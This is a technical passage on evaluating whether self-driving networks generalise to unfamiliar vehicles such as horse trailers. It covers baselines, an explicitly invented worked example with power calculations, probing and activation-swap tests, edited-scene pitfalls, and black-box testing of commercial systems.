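A network might respond correctly to a horse trailer by copying the response to a similar scene in its training data. The best check is to compare the network with a simple program that searches the training data for the scene most like the test scene and returns the path the human driver took. If the network does no better than this program, its success is not evidence of abstraction.

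The program should judge what is "most like" by comparing the road layout, the ego vehicle's speed and the positions of other objects as well as pixels, because comparing pixels alone would make it a weak rival. It should not use the trained network's activity, which may already contain the abstraction that the program is supposed to do without.

The most useful test scenes are ones where copying the closest recorded case would give the wrong response. For example, the closest match to a horse trailer in a driveway might be a shed in a driveway, which drivers passed at full speed. A network that only stores recorded cases would pass the trailer at full speed too.

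### A worked example

The results in this example are invented. The laboratory trained a network on data that contained no horse trailers. In each test scene, the rear of a horse trailer is level with the kerb at the end of a driveway, and a hedge hides the car that is about to reverse it into the road. The network yields correctly if it slows enough to let the trailer out. A network that slowed for everything would otherwise get a perfect score, so each scene has a second version with a crate in place of the trailer. To get credit for the pair, the network must yield to the trailer and drive past the crate normally.

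The network handles 90 per cent of the scenes with familiar trailers, such as caravans and boat trailers, and 80 per cent of those with horse trailers. To decide how many scenes it needs, the laboratory uses the standard approximation for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap where there is none to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. With proportions of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 scenes per group. Several frames from one driveway count as one scene.

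With 180 successes out of 200 for familiar trailers and 160 out of 200 for horse trailers, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17. So the network probably does worse on the new type, but it still handles most cases. Showing that there is hardly any gap would take more scenes, because the laboratory would need about 680 per group to detect a drop from 90 to 85 per cent.

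Two comparisons help to explain the 80 per cent. The second network, which trained with horse trailers, scores 89 per cent on the same scenes, so most of the gap comes from the missing examples. The program that copies the nearest recorded case scores 35 per cent, which is strong evidence that the first network does more than store cases. But neither comparison shows whether the network has formed an abstraction or uses a good shortcut, such as slowing for anything with wheels. The laboratory needs the probe and the exchange of activity between trailer and crate to distinguish the two.

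| Yielding to horse trailers | "Vehicle" probe on horse trailers | Plan after inserting the trailer's activity in place of the crate's | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Beats its baselines | Slows down | The network represents horse trailers as vehicles and uses this to plan |
| 80% | Beats its baselines | Unchanged | The information is there, but something else causes the yielding, or the exchange missed the right part |
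| 80% | No better than baselines | Slows down | The network uses something that distinguishes trailers from crates, perhaps only wheels, or has the category in a form that the probe can't detect |
| 80% | No better than baselines | Unchanged | A shortcut is likely, though both methods may have missed a concept |
| 30% | Beats its baselines | Unchanged | The network recognises the vehicle but gives this too little weight |
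| 30% | No better than baselines | Slows down only with activity from familiar trailers | The network has a usable category that is too narrow to include horse trailers |

Even the result in the top row could come from a cue. The laboratory should repeat the test with the wheels hidden by long grass, and with a crate on wheels that has no drawbar and nothing to pull it. It should also train several networks from different random starting weights, because results from one network on 200 scenes are weak evidence of what the same training would produce again.

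If the network recognises the trailer but doesn't slow down, the laboratory could freeze most of it and retrain only the part that outputs the path. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *ReactBench-AD* with ReCogDrive, a driving model built on a vision-language model. They retrained its output stage on scenes with pedestrians and cars inserted into its path, then tested it with animals. Seeing the animal raised the share of safe plans by 0.1 percentage points before the retraining and by 28.1 points afterwards. The team takes this to suggest that the frozen part already represented whether the path was blocked. The original vision-language model was surely trained on pictures of animals, so the experiment is more a test of whether the driving model uses what it represents than of whether it learned this from driving data.

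### Edited scenes that differ in one thing only

Many of these tests depend on pairs of scenes that are identical except for one object. A simulator can produce them exactly, but its pictures don't look quite real, and a network trained on camera footage may respond to that. Editing real footage avoids this problem, but the network may respond to traces of the editing.

Theodoridis and colleagues render three-dimensional models of people and cars into real recordings, placing them correctly in every camera and earlier frame and changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. A standard object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 per cent of the front-camera pictures. Because a retrained network might learn to brake for any sign of editing, the team put the object beside the ego vehicle's path, where braking was unnecessary, in half of the edited training scenes. They also tested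 ReCogDrive on 308 real scenes with unedited pictures and a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the speed it received as its own so that it appeared to be heading for a collision. The retrained version planned safely in 54.2 per cent of these cases, compared with 6.8 per cent before retraining.

Cercola and colleagues also avoided inserting anything, by using a vehicle that was already ahead of the ego vehicle in 38 reconstructed drives. They either let this vehicle drive on as recorded or stopped it at a place it had passed in the recording. Alpamayo never touched the vehicle when it drove on, but did so in 42 per cent of the runs in which the vehicle stopped.

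Image generators are quicker to use than three-dimensional models. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) can replace an object in a driving video with one from a single reference picture, while keeping the layout and motion of the scene. A tester could use this to turn a recorded caravan into a horse trailer. *SparseWAM* (2026) gives an image editor one-sentence instructions, for example to remove the vehicle directly in front and fill the gap with road. It also changes daytime scenes to night or rain, which helps show how much a plan changes when the traffic stays the same.

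*SparseWAM* warns in its appendix that such editing "can fail silently", for example by altering other vehicles or leaving part of the object visible. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a test on roadside camera pictures, the editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0 per cent of attempts to remove a vehicle but 76.7 per cent of attempts to insert one. An inserted vehicle has to match the lane, scale, light and ground, and even one that blends in well may have the wrong geometry.

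Someone therefore has to inspect the edited scenes. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited hazards into nuScenes recordings and used a vision-language model to filter the results, which left 3,181 of 3,446 pairs. People checked 168 of these and accepted 163. At that rate, about 6 of the 200 horse-trailer scenes would still be faulty. If the network failed on all 6, they would account for 3 of the 10 points in the example. Comparing two edited scenes, one with a trailer and one with a crate, is safer than comparing an edited scene with an original, because both then contain traces of editing.

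The laboratory also has to know how much the model's plan varies when the scene stays the same. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects one at a time from 210 nuScenes pictures and measured how far the path planned by Alpamayo 1 moved. When they repeated this with three different random seeds, only 5.7 per cent of the objects kept the same rank in order of influence, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. The model's plans may have been unusually unstable because it received a single still picture from one camera, whereas it normally receives input from several cameras. Still, a shift after removing a car is weak evidence unless it is larger than the variation across many runs of the unaltered scene.

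### Testing a model from outside

Only the company that makes a commercial driving network can run the whole procedure on it, because outsiders can't choose its training data and usually can't see its internal activity. *Lao Siji* was able to run the shipped model of openpilot, a driver-assistance system, in reconstructions of real scenes without changing its weights. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are also open to inspection, which is partly why so many recent studies use them. But researchers can't remove horse trailers from the data these models have already been trained on.

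Outsiders can still test the behaviour of a closed system. On a test track, they could park an invented vehicle in one driveway and a crate of the same size in another, or have a car disappear behind lorries and see whether the system waits for it to come out. These tests can show that a system lacks some knowledge of cars, or that it handles cases that no stored scene could cover. But they can't show whether it slows for the invented vehicle because it represents a vehicle or because it responds to some cue that the testers didn't think to remove. To settle that, a company would have to let independent researchers run probes and exchanges on its network, or publish its own results along with the predictions it wrote down beforehand.
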